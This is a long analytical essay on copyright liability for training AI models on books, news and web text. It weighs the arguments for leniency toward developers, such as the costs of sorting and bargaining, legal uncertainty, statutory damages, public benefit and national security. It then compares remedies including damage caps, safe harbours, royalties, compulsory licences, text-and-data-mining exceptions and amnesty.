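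An indemnity protects a customer only to the extent that the developer can pay. A hospital choosing between two models therefore has a reason to prefer the one from the wealthier company, and someone who downloads an open model usually gets no indemnity. This probably helps the largest developers win business customers. There is very little public evidence of how often they have had to pay, so what these promises cost them is unknown.

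### Licence prices and the barrier to entry

Developers can also reduce their exposure by buying licences. Ghaffary's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic's competitors, such as OpenAI, signed multimillion-dollar deals with publishers partly to avoid litigation, and that Anthropic had disclosed no such deals when it settled. Most contracts are confidential, but some prices have become public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the two newspaper prices below, Reuters reported Reddit's, and the Authors Guild described the book offer.

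| Owner and buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services | Current and archived news |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Articles and recipes, for training and display |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Access to users' posts |
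| HarperCollins and an unnamed technology company, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, split equally with the author | Selected nonfiction |

At these prices, the first three deals together cost about $130 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's average revenue for a single day in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $20 million couldn't afford any of them. The Department of Justice argued against requiring licences, telling the New York court that smaller companies might lack the money for them, which could leave the training of language models to an oligopoly.

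Ghaffary quotes the law professor Deven Desai as saying that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". If training on purchased books is fair use, a developer could lawfully acquire a million of them for about $20 million, plus the cost of scanning. If training requires a licence at the HarperCollins price, a million books would cost $5 billion for three years. Very few companies could pay that much, though many well-funded start-ups could pay $20 million.

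The government's argument is therefore correct if small developers need a million licensed books and owners charge everyone the HarperCollins price. Neither condition is certain. A large company paid the HarperCollins price for titles it wanted, and publishers might accept less from a small buyer, or take a share of its revenue instead of a fixed fee. The builders of the Common Pile also trained a respectable small model without buying any licences. The Department of Justice says only that smaller companies might not be able to pay.

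Rightsholders can reply that free text would also favour the largest developers, because they have the most computing power to use on it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a $5 billion book licence would add less than 1 percent to that sum. Companies such as Google and Meta also hold text posted on their own services, which competitors can't simply download. Very few companies could train a leading model even if the text were free, so removing licence fees would do little to increase competition.

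Licence fees could matter much more for smaller models. A university or start-up that spends $2 million training a specialised model might have to abandon it if the text cost another $2 million. The entry-barrier argument is therefore strongest for developers who are not trying to match OpenAI or Anthropic, but most of the large claims are against companies competing at that level.

The Department of Justice also predicts that licence fees would mostly go to established media companies, because they own so much text. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* warns that licensing would "dramatically expand the market power of major media companies". The known deals mostly support this, since they went to owners who had large collections and could negotiate for all of them at once. For example, Google pays Reddit for posts that Reddit's users wrote. A hobbyist who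 runs her own beekeeping site has nobody to negotiate a licence for her.

Uncertainty about the law is itself a barrier for small developers. A large company can train first, litigate for years and settle if it has to, but a single suit could use up a small company's money before any judge rules, as Ross said had happened to it.

### Why developers disclose less about their data

A copyright owner usually needs some evidence that a developer copied her work before she can sue, and developers have sometimes supplied that evidence themselves. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the *Bartz* authors used a research paper Anthropic published in December 2021. Anthropic's researchers had written that they took most of one dataset from the Pile and that 32 percent of it was "internet books". Anyone could look up what was in the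 Pile, so the authors could check for their own books.

Meta also named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama models, and authors sued the company in July 2023. When it released Llama 2 later that month, Meta said only that the training data came from publicly available sources. The release came only eleven days after the suit, so the suit alone probably doesn't explain the change, although Meta's lawyers may well have expected to be sued.

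EleutherAI gives more direct evidence in its announcement of the Common Pile. It says that lawsuits have made companies much less open about their data without much changing how they obtain it, and that researchers at some companies cited lawsuits as the reason they could not publish work on training data. EleutherAI builds open datasets and wants more of them, and it did not name the researchers, but people inside the companies are in a good position to know why a paper was held back.

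This secrecy has causes besides lawsuits. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the training data, citing competition and safety. Authors first sued OpenAI three months later. A company that has spent heavily on selecting and cleaning its text has a commercial reason to hide its methods even if nobody can sue it.

Whatever its cause, secrecy about training data makes models harder for outsiders to study. Cooper and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had memorised less of *The Alchemist* than Llama, but couldn't tell whether this was because of how their developers trained them or because they had never trained on the whole book. If the training methods made the difference, other developers could copy them. Because Mistral's training data is undisclosed, the Norwegian researchers also couldn't explain why publishers' text barely helped the model.

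Poor records can also save a developer money, as they did when Alsup left the badly labelled Books3 files out of the *Bartz* class. A company that expects to be sued can't lawfully destroy evidence, but that outcome doesn't encourage it to keep a careful list of the works it uses. An owner would also need such a list to request payment or removal.

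## Weighing the case for leniency

Large claims can push a developer to settle, hide its data or close. That alone is no reason for the law to go easy, since liability for infringement is supposed to cost infringers something. Advocates of leniency need further premises. They rarely state them all in one place, but the pieces appear in court filings, lobbying papers and law reviews, and together they make roughly this argument:

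1. Developers could not practicably separate protected text from free text.
2. The law on training was unsettled when they copied it.
3. The owner of each work loses very little, and bargaining with her would cost more than the licence is worth.
4. Congress did not design per-work damages for a defendant that copies millions of works.
5. The public gains a great deal from the models.
6. Heavy liability in the United States helps foreign rivals.

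Advocates of leniency argue that a court or Congress should reduce or remove what developers would otherwise owe. If one of their premises fails, the others can still hold, but the premises support different amounts of leniency for different developers.

### Who holds which view

Few people explicitly ask for leniency, because a defendant that did so would come close to admitting infringement. Developers and their supporters mostly argue fair use instead, citing the same facts that would support leniency. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* that 26 of the first 52 outside briefs in the New York litigation supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight supported neither.

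The US administration supports OpenAI. The Justice Department's filing was apparently the government's first in any of these cases, and it is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The White House had already declared in March 2026 that training does not violate copyright law. It invited Congress to consider helping owners license their works collectively, but not to decide when developers need a licence. The Copyright Office disagrees with much of this. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, recounts that the day after the Office head's report on training came out, the administration told her she was being removed. The motive is disputed, and the courts have protected her position while she challenges the removal.

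In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says that fair use benefits everyone and that the newspaper wants an "undeserved payday". The Chamber of Progress, a group backed by technology companies, came closer to asking for leniency in October 2025, when it urged President Trump to have government lawyers oppose large classes of plaintiffs and "heavily compounded" statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

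Hendrix lists the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the Authors Alliance among OpenAI's supporters. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025) records that library groups had also backed Ross against Thomson Reuters. Libraries rely on fair use for their own scanning, so they have reason to fear a ruling that narrows it, whatever they think of OpenAI. The Authors Guild, the Copyright Alliance, the main publishers' associations, the Hollywood writers' guilds and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the other side.

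Among scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made an early and influential case for developers in "Fair Learning", a 2021 law review article. Matthew Sag supports neither party but agrees with most of the government's filing. Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor, also signed a brief for neither side. Her criticism of statutory damages, which long predates these suits, bears more directly on leniency than most of the fair-use arguments do.

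### Whether developers could have separated the text

The separation premise combines two different problems. With old books, a developer may not know whether a text is protected, and HathiTrust's trained reviewers could not settle the status of three in ten of the books they reviewed. There is hardly any doubt that recent web pages are protected. A developer that kept a 2019 article about beekeeping wanted the article and had no easy way to get permission, so its problem was bargaining rather than identifying protected text.

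A critic will say that the developer could have left out any text it couldn't clear, as the Common Pile did. The usual reply is that models trained on free text alone fall well short of the leading ones. Even if that is true, it shows that the developer needed the protected text, not that it couldn't identify it.

How much the premise excuses depends on what the developer did. The developer in the earlier example made a serious effort to avoid protected books. It filtered a million books, missed 4,000 of the 400,000 protected ones, and could owe $3 million for them at the ordinary minimum. A developer that runs no filter copies all 400,000 and owes $300 million at the same rate. The difficulty of sorting explains only the 4,000 that the filter would have missed, so a judge who accepted the premise completely should still charge the second developer in full for the other 396,000.

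If the best available filter was much worse than that, the excuse applies to more books. But the developer would have to show how well a filter would have worked, and a developer that never tried to sort the books will have little evidence.

The premise gives almost no help to a developer that knowingly takes books from a shadow library, because the developer knows from the source what it is getting. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from LibGen in 2018, and again after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. It also alleges that they understood the site was illegal, and that the company renamed its "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" collections "Books1" and "Books2" in its published paper on GPT-3. If so, the people who built the corpus knew which part of it came from LibGen. Much of the evidence is blacked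 out in the public version of the brief, and Judge Stein has not ruled on these claims.

Shadow libraries also hold public-domain books, some of which may be hard to tell from the rest. But a developer could get public-domain books elsewhere, and the pirate catalogues that Anthropic downloaded were good enough for lawyers to match their entries to registered works.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in another suit over language models that making fair use depend on where data came from would undermine established rights (EFF, 2026). In an earlier article, which Techdirt reposted as *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, it wrote that fair use is not "a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". The Copyright Alliance argues instead that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

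Even if the EFF is right about fair use, its point does not apply to leniency. A developer that asks for leniency is asking the court to excuse what it did, so its conduct is one of the main things to consider. Equal leniency for everyone would also make sorting a waste of money, since the developer that paid for a filter would be treated no better than the one that downloaded LibGen.

### Copying before the law was clear

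When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, no American court had ruled on training a generative model. The nearest precedents, on plagiarism software and Google Books, favoured copying for analysis. *Training is Everything* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2023) describes how scholars had defended that kind of copying for years. A developer could reasonably have believed that training was lawful, and two judges have since found that it was, at least on the facts before them.

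The law on pirated copies was clearer. The Authors Guild cites decisions from the early 2000s in which courts held that people who downloaded music instead of buying it could not claim fair use. The first LibGen download it alleges came more than a decade later. Still, Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of a lawful use in 2025, so the question was not entirely settled.

Excusing companies because the law was uncertain rewards copying before asking permission. A company that doubts whether it needs permission can ask for it, buy a licence or wait. Suppose one company pays $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, the price HarperCollins got. Its rival copies the same books and loses in court, but is ordered to pay only the minimum award of $750 per book because the law was unclear. The rival pays 15 percent of the licence price, several years late, and has had a product on sale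 the whole time. To avoid this, a court would have to make the copier pay at least as much as the company that bought a licence, which limits how lenient the court can be.

Advocates can reply that somebody has to act before a court will rule, because American federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions. Google didn't win its case over scanned books until about a decade after it began scanning. If losing had meant certain ruin, Google might not have tried, and readers would have gone without a search tool that turned out to be lawful.

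If a developer acted in good faith but loses in court, legal uncertainty is a good reason to spare it the punitive part of the award. The statute already does this to some extent, because a developer that reasonably believed its copying was lawful has a strong argument against the $150,000 maximum. Uncertainty is a much weaker reason to spare the developer from compensating the owner, who didn't choose to take the risk. Once a binding appeals ruling goes against a practice, a developer that continues it can no longer plead that the law was unclear.

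### Small losses and costly bargains

In a passage that Torrance and Tomlinson quote, Lemley and Casey wrote that training sets contain millions of works with thousands of owners, so "there is no plausible option simply to license" them all. On this view, a successful copyright claim over training stops the use altogether instead of getting owners paid, unless Congress steps in.

Here is an example with invented but modest figures. Suppose a developer would pay ten cents to train on a web page, and the page's owner would accept. Finding the owner and agreeing on terms takes an employee ten minutes, which costs about $8 at $50 an hour. For a corpus of two billion documents, owners would receive $200 million and the bargaining would cost nearly $17 billion, so the deals don't happen even though both sides want them. Sag argues that collective licensing won't solve this. ASCAP, which licenses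 music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, handles millions of rights, and he thinks that model cannot work for billions.

Rightsholders answer that developers are already buying licences. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Getty Images, Princeton University Press and several music companies. OpenAI says that more than 20 publications have partnered with it. In a joint statement quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group’s Suit Against Anthropic* (2026), four organisations representing publishers and authors warned that the new partnerships "will not be fully realized" under a broad fair-use ruling.

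Whether licensing is practical depends on the text. One contract can cover a newspaper's whole archive, but no single contract covers everything that individuals have posted on the open web. Sag accepts that a market is developing for concentrated, valuable collections, but says that these are a tiny fraction of what the leading models need. The difficulty of licensing can therefore explain why a developer didn't license the open web, but not why it didn't license a large publisher's books.

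The premise is also strongest where developers already owe the least. Owners like the beekeeper seldom register their work, and without registration they can claim only their actual losses, which may be a few cents. Nearly all the money at stake in these suits is for registered books, news and songs, and many of their owners have a rights department that responds to permission requests.

A small loss per work also does not settle whether a developer should pay nothing. In a brief quoted by Albanese, the publishers' associations complain that uncompensated copying transfers value to industries that "neither incurred the costs nor assumed the risks" of producing the works. In the example above, the developer keeps $200 million that would otherwise go to a very large number of mostly unpaid writers. That is about one day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The company could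 easily afford the sum, so the case for excusing it rests on the cost of delivering ten cents to each owner, and would largely disappear if somebody found a cheap way to do that.

Copyright owners may also lose more than a fee. The Authors Guild says that AI-written books are already flooding the market, but the court has little data on this. In October 2026 Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI pointed out that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing that. According to Albanese, the study's author denies a conflict of interest, but the plaintiffs did not oppose striking it. For novelists at least, the claim that each owner loses very little is therefore as poorly supported as the claim that they lose a lot.

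### Damages multiplied by millions

The premise about per-work damages is the best supported of the six. Even the minimum awards on the news publishers' claims could come to about $8 billion, before anyone considers whether OpenAI acted in good faith. The per-work formula does not depend on what the works are worth or what the owners lost.

Samuelson and Tara Wheatland argued in a 2009 article that Congress had given courts very little guidance on choosing a figure within the range, and that the resulting awards were often arbitrary and sometimes grossly excessive. Their examples came from ordinary infringement and file-sharing. Training on a mixed corpus makes the problem worse, because a small change in the figure per work changes the total by billions.

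Defenders of the statutory damages formula argue that Congress knew computers made mass copying easy when it last raised the amounts, in a 1999 law aimed at digital piracy. But Congress was thinking mainly of software pirates and people sharing files, and there is no sign that it imagined one company copying most of the books in print.

The other answer is that deterrence can justify damages above the owner's loss if most infringers get away with it. Suppose a developer saves $20 by not buying a book and expects the owner to catch it one time in ten. Buying is then the cheaper choice only if damages exceed $200. By the same reasoning, the $750 minimum suits an infringer whose chance of being caught is a little under 3 percent.

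Small publishers may well face odds like that. Shimel, who runs one, says he can't tell which companies used his articles, and that an owner "cannot license a use it cannot see". But the *New York Times* had the means to investigate and sue, and any leading developer can now expect a suit. For a well-known company that copied from well-known publishers, a multiple of 37 is hard to justify on grounds of deterrence alone.

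A discount for infringing on a larger scale would be odd if damages were only meant to compensate, since a million authors have lost a million times as much as one. But damages can also punish. Anthropic's seven million files came from a few decisions to download whole collections, and it is not obvious that a court should punish each file as though somebody had chosen it separately.

The Department of Justice discusses remedies only in a footnote. It says that any remedy for the future must go no further than the plaintiffs need, and that a "tiny sliver" of outputs reproducing articles could not justify massive liability for training. That argument would help OpenAI if only the chatbot's answers infringed. It does not answer the authors' claim over the LibGen downloads, on which the Department takes no position.

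### What the public gains and who should pay

OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, for help with anything from running a business to understanding the health system. The Justice Department cites scientific results, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. These gains are large, and most of them go to people other than the developers' shareholders.

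The benefits of AI models count in favour of leniency only where they exceed what developers could have achieved with free, purchased and licensed text. Nobody knows how big that difference is for the leading models. Bias is one reason to think it matters. Amanda Levendowski, a law professor whose work Torrance and Tomlinson summarise, argues that fear of liability steers developers towards low-risk texts, which are unrepresentative of how people write and think now. Harvard's collection of old public-domain books is an example of such texts.

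A large public benefit is a reason to let developers use the text, but it doesn't by itself show that they should get it for free. Hospitals benefit the public and still pay for electricity. The argument also depends on the claim that making developers pay would prevent the benefit.

In the *Kadrey* ruling, Judge Chhabria called the suggestion that copyright rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that the companies expected to make billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, and that if they needed protected works as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them. Developers such as OpenAI often argue that they could not have trained their models without copyrighted text, but the greater that need, the more willing to pay one would expect them to be.

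Later events support him in the case of the largest companies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and later held the biggest share offering on record. His answer is less convincing in other cases. A university lab with no revenue can't pay, and even a rich company can't pay an owner it cannot identify. He was also talking about paying to use the works, which is a very different burden from paying $150,000 for each of them. An award on that scale could have destroyed Anthropic in 2025, but the technology would have survived because several competitors were selling similar models.

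Authors weigh these gains against the lost incentive to write. The Authors Guild calls OpenAI's models "an existential threat to those who write and publish books". The size of the effect surely depends on the kind of writing. The beekeeper never expected any money, so a missing licence fee won't stop her. A novelist might get $2,500 as her half of a HarperCollins licence, which probably wouldn't determine whether she writes another book. Losing licence fees would affect a newspaper more. The $20–25 million a year that Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* would cover roughly 130 to 170 journalists at $150,000 each.

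The more serious threat to novelists is competition from what the models write. Payment for training does little to reduce it, because a model trained entirely on licensed novels could produce just as many competing books. So the incentive objection is a strong reason to pay news publishers, whose new work developers need every day, but a weaker reason to demand large damages for novelists. Novelists have a better argument based on fairness, since the companies took what other buyers pay for.

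### The national-interest argument

OpenAI linked copyright to competition with China in its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI plan, and TechSpot reports its argument that free access to training data was essential to keeping the American lead. Eighteen months later the Department of Justice told the New York court much the same. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI matters to national security, for example in analysing intelligence and recommending targets for missile strikes.
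2. Foreign adversaries want the same capabilities.
3. Rules that make AI harder to develop would burden American companies, but not competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect" American intellectual property.
4. Such rules would therefore give those competitors an advantage.

Few people dispute the first two steps, and the third is at least partly right. A company that trains its models in China faces little risk under American copyright law until it brings them to the United States.

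This argument is weakest on how large the advantage would be. The Department claims only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation", and takes no position on whether it would threaten the industry's existence. Licensing even a million books at the HarperCollins price would add less than 1 percent to Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, and an increase that small is unlikely to decide who leads. An order to withdraw a leading model would be far more disruptive, especially if government agencies were using it. The national interest is therefore a much better argument against destroying models than against paying authors.

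Shimel's main objection is about who should pay. If the country needs his articles to win the AI race, he writes, "the United States can pay the invoice". He has an obvious interest, since he sells articles, but the point is fair, and the law already provides for such payment. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner can claim compensation from the government when a company infringes the copyright for the government and with its consent. In its filing, the Department expressly denies that OpenAI's copying was of this kind.

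That denial is consistent with the Department's view that training does not infringe copyright, since there would then be nothing to compensate. But leniency is needed only if training does infringe, and in that case the government is describing a national need and asking writers to pay for it.

Shimel also notes that Congress is considering a bill against foreign companies that copy the capabilities of American models. He presents this as hypocrisy, since a separate bill would give authors only a way to find out whether a developer had used their work. The inconsistency doesn't refute the security argument, but it does suggest that some of the benefit of free training data would reach foreign rivals, because a company that can learn from an American model's answers also benefits from the data used to train it.

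Courts may have trouble using the national security argument because national security is not among the four fair-use factors, though judges can consider public benefits. Sag, who agrees with most of the filing, would be surprised if a judge cited it as a reason for a ruling, but not if it had some influence "below the surface". Congress could weigh the argument openly, and could also decide to pay.

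### Lower damages or full exemption

The premises about the developer's blame can't justify a full exemption, however strong the evidence for them. An honest mistake about a book's copyright status or the law makes punishment less appropriate, but it doesn't reduce the copyright owner's loss. Only the premises about bargaining costs and the wider public could justify leaving her with no compensation.

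| Premise | The most it could support | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Protected text was hard to separate | Lower damages | Works that a serious attempt at sorting missed |
| The law was unsettled | Lower damages | Copying done before courts had ruled |
| Bargaining costs more than the licence is worth | Exemption | Texts whose owners a developer can't find or pay cheaply |
| Per-work damages don't fit mass copying | Lower damages | Claims over very many registered works |
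| The public gains from the models | Exemption, if payment would prevent the gains | Perhaps universities, small companies and open projects |
| Liability helps foreign rivals | Exemption, if payment would cost the country its lead | Leading developers, but the condition looks doubtful |

On present evidence, the bargaining premise comes closest to justifying an exemption, and it does so for orphan works and most of the open web. Even for these works, Lemley and Casey's remark about Congress is consistent with a scheme that collects one payment from each developer without requiring the developer to find every owner.

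A developer that knowingly used a shadow library is in a much weaker position. It can't claim that it failed to recognise protected books, and it could have bought most of them. The uncertainty over training is only a limited excuse for the downloads. Its best remaining argument is that the statutory formula produces an absurd total. A judge could accept that and still make it pay considerably more per book than a developer whose filter missed a few thousand protected books.

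## Choosing a form of leniency

A jury can already be lenient by choosing a low award for each work, and Congress could go further, with anything from a limit on total damages to a full exemption. These options differ in what the developer pays and what it has to prove, and a developer that downloaded works from a shadow library would be penalized under some of them but not others.

### Lower awards and caps

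The mildest form of leniency is an award near the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, which needs no new law. The developer pays the owners, and to get the low figure it has to convince the jury that it took care, for example by showing records of how it tested its filter. A jury can also set one sum for books the filter missed and a much higher one for books from a pirate site.

Developers learn the size of the award only at the verdict, so a claim over many works can still push them to settle. Congress could reduce this uncertainty with guidelines, such as reserving awards above the minimum for developers that made no serious attempt to separate copyrighted from public-domain text. A company could exploit these by writing careful policies that its engineers ignore, so a jury would need to see how well the filter worked.

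A cap limits total damages, however many works the developer copied. In class actions over misleading loan disclosures, the US Truth in Lending Act limits statutory damages to the lesser of $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth. The Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal also has a cap, of $30,000 per case, but the defendant can refuse to take part.

The main weakness of a simple cap is that it requires no proof of good conduct. At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,000 per book, a developer reaches a $100 million cap after roughly 33,000 books and pays nothing for the rest, so the developers that copied the most benefit the most. Tying the cap to net worth would spare small companies, but a large company could then train its models through a subsidiary with few assets. Congress could exclude wilful infringement, which would leave liability for most shadow-library downloads uncapped,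 but the parties would then fight over wilfulness with billions of dollars at stake.

### A safe harbour for careful developers

Under a safe harbour, a developer that proves it carried out certain duties owes little or nothing for the works it missed. Online hosts have had one since 1998. A site that removes infringing uploads when owners complain, and meets some other conditions, owes no damages for them. A closer model is a bill on orphan works that the Senate passed in 2008 but the House did not. Under the bill, someone who had searched diligently for an owner without success would have owed only reasonable compensation if the owner later appeared.

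For training, Congress might require a developer to avoid known shadow libraries, check old books against renewal records, obey machine-readable objections, record where each file came from, and remove a work when its owner asks. The developer would pay for these steps. Owners of copyrighted works that the steps missed would get a modest fee instead of damages, so they would bear part of the loss.

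The duties have to be steps that a developer can take. California's Assembly Bill 412 would make developers list the registered works in their training data. The EFF argued in June 2026, in an article under Techdirt's *ai training* tag, that nobody could comply. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to compare a corpus with, and software companies can register code without revealing it publicly. This is a good argument against requiring developers to find every registered work, but a much weaker one against requiring them to check a particular source, such as the renewal records for American books.

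A duty to remove works would also have limits. Deleting a file from a corpus is easy, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee report that there seems to be no practical way to remove a particular work from a trained model. The duty would therefore have to cover the corpus and the next model, perhaps with an output filter for the current one.

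Developers would probably do only what the list of duties required. If Congress accepted any filter that catches 90 percent of protected books, a company would have little reason to pay for one that catches 99 percent. A company might also buy its corpus from a supplier that did the downloading, then cite its own compliance. To prevent this, the duties would have to include checking the supplier's sources.

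### Royalties in place of injunctions

A judge who finds infringement can let the developer keep using its model if it pays the copyright owners a continuing royalty. The Supreme Court raised this possibility in 2001, when it ruled against the *New York Times* for letting databases carry freelancers' articles without the writers' permission. The Court said that its ruling did not require an injunction, and that courts and Congress could draw on existing ways of paying authors.

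The developer would pay damages for past use and royalties from then on. To avoid an injunction, it would in practice have to show that withdrawing the model would do far more harm than keeping it in use. It might still have to delete any pirated files.

Setting a royalty is hard. In a patent case over Toyota's hybrid cars, a court first set the royalty at $25 per car, then raised it to $98 after an appeal. A book in a training corpus is harder to price than a component in a car because its separate effect on the model is too small to measure. A company that expects a royalty rather than a ban can also copy first and wait for a court to set the royalty, so an author who would have refused at any price loses that choice.

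### Collective and compulsory licences

An organisation that represents many copyright owners can sell a single collective licence for all their works. An extended collective licence also covers works by other owners in the same field unless they opt out. Under a compulsory licence, owners cannot refuse permission, and officials usually set the price.

Competing copyright owners who agree on a price may break competition law, so the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests letting them bargain collectively "without incurring antitrust liability". This would probably achieve little unless courts first reject the fair-use defence, because a developer that thinks it can train on their work without paying has little reason to bargain.

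The United States already has a compulsory licence for songs. Perlmutter (2026), the head of the Copyright Office, told the Senate that overseeing the bodies that run it is one of the Office's newer tasks. Streaming services pay a single collecting body, which looks for the owners. When that body began work in 2021, the services gave it $424 million for songs whose owners they had not matched or paid. Under a similar licence for AI training, the owners of web pages would be much harder to find.

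If a compulsory licence required developers to pay for each protected work in a mixed corpus, someone would still have to separate those works from the public-domain text. Developers could skip that sorting by paying a share of revenue instead, but they would then in effect pay for public-domain text as well. The collecting body would still have to work out who should get the money, and people could register large amounts of machine-written text to claim a share.

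In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed charging AI developers a share of their revenue. The proposal, made in a working paper with no legal force, would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright owners could not opt out. Once a developer earned money from its system, it would pay royalties to a central body at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. In principle, the lawful-access condition excludes shadow libraries. Nasscom, the main association of India's technology industry, dissented. A developer could try to reduce its royalties by selling the model as part of a larger product and attributing most of the price to the other parts.

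Australia's government has struggled to settle on a scheme. In October 2025 it ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception and said it would look at paid collective licensing (Bloomberg Law, *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges*, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister promised that companies would not train on Australian work without the artist's control (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists statutory, collective and voluntary licensing as the models under consultation.

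Two months later, a senator published confidential consultation documents containing proposals more favourable to developers. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under one, a company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material unless its owner had digitally protected it. Under the other, collecting societies would license the work of their members and non-members in the same industry, with the same exception for protected material.

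The first option is easy to abuse, because a developer could sign the cheapest qualifying deals and use everyone else's work without paying. In a letter to the prime minister in October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholder groups objected to both options. They said the plans would reverse the default by letting companies take content without permission, and would destroy the voluntary licensing market. The government says it is still consulting.

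The U.S. Copyright Office also prefers voluntary deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the Office had practical and principled reservations about compulsory licences and opt-outs and recommended leaving the licensing market alone for now.

### Text-and-data-mining exceptions

Text-and-data-mining exceptions require no payment, so copyright owners bear the cost unless they can opt out and then sell a licence. The main exceptions in force differ considerably.

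| Rule | Who can use it | Can owners opt out? | Must the copier have lawful access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | No | Yes |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone not copying to enjoy the work's expression | No | Not expressly |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, for computational data analysis | No | Yes |
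| UK | Anyone, for non-commercial research only | No | Yes |

The two EU articles come from a 2019 directive. Under Article 4, the developer of a commercial model has to show that it had lawful access and that the owner had not opted out. Under the directive, owners of online text should opt out in a machine-readable way, such as through instructions to crawlers. This works badly when copies spread, because if the beekeeper blocks crawlers on her own site but someone reposts her article elsewhere, a crawler will find a copy without the opt-out.

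Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and obeying opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. The official template for this summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not each work, so an author often can't tell whether a developer used her book. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to keep their crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers.

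These exceptions may not protect the finished product. The Munich court refused to apply the German version to memorised lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot.

Japan's rule is more generous because it covers commercial training and owners cannot opt out. But it does not apply if even part of the purpose is to let people enjoy the expression in a work, for instance by generating material similar to the original. It also excludes copying that would unreasonably prejudice the owner. Japan's official 2024 guidelines give the example of copying a database that its owner already licenses for data analysis. They also warn developers that knowingly collecting from pirate sites makes them more likely to be held responsible for infringing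 outputs.

In Singapore, a developer can't rely on the section 244 exception if it bypassed a paywall, or if it copied from a site that it knew or should have known was a flagrant pirate site. It may share its copies only so that others can check its results or collaborate on research. The exception is therefore nearly useless to a group that wants to publish a corpus, though it can help a company training its own model.

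Exceptions limited to research are open to a different abuse, in which a nonprofit assembles a dataset under the exception and a company then trains on it. In 2024 a Hamburg court accepted the research defence of LAION, a nonprofit that had built a free dataset of image links and captions, although companies could use the dataset too.

Several governments have considered a broad new exception and backed away. Britain favoured one with an opt-out until March 2026, when ministers said it was no longer their preferred choice. Little had replaced it by October. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the chair of the culture committee had to write to a minister to find out who was responsible for the policy. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training works, and the government replied in August that it would examine best practice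 on disclosure as part of a wider review. Hong Kong has dropped its planned exception in favour of voluntary licences, according to Creative First, an advocacy site for rightsholders.

### Full exemption and amnesty

Congress could enact a full exemption, under which training would never infringe. Developers would owe nothing for training on a work and would have to prove only that they copied it for that purpose. If the exemption covered only the training copies, a developer could still owe damages for downloading works from a shadow library, as Anthropic did. If it also covered acquisition, a company could call almost any archive training data and keep it indefinitely.

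Israel's justice ministry came fairly close to this position in a 2022 opinion, where it concluded that training is fair use in most cases. The ministry was interpreting existing law, and it said the opinion did not protect the resulting products.

An amnesty would forgive training before a certain date and leave the ordinary rules in place afterwards. Congress did something similar for music streaming in 2018, when it created a new compulsory licence for songs. In lawsuits filed from the start of that year, a service was safe from statutory damages for past copying if it had tried in good faith to find the owners and paid the royalties it owed. Songwriters therefore still got some money for past copying, whereas authors would get none under a pure amnesty for training.

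The filing date caused a rush to sue. Wixen Music Publishing sued Spotify for at least $1.6 billion in the last days of 2017. An amnesty for developers could cause them to rush to copy as much as possible before the deadline, unless Congress chose a date that had already passed. Developers would have to prove when they made each copy. If the amnesty covered copying from shadow libraries, it would forgive the least excusable copying, but excluding it would remove much of the amnesty's value to the companies facing the largest claims over books.

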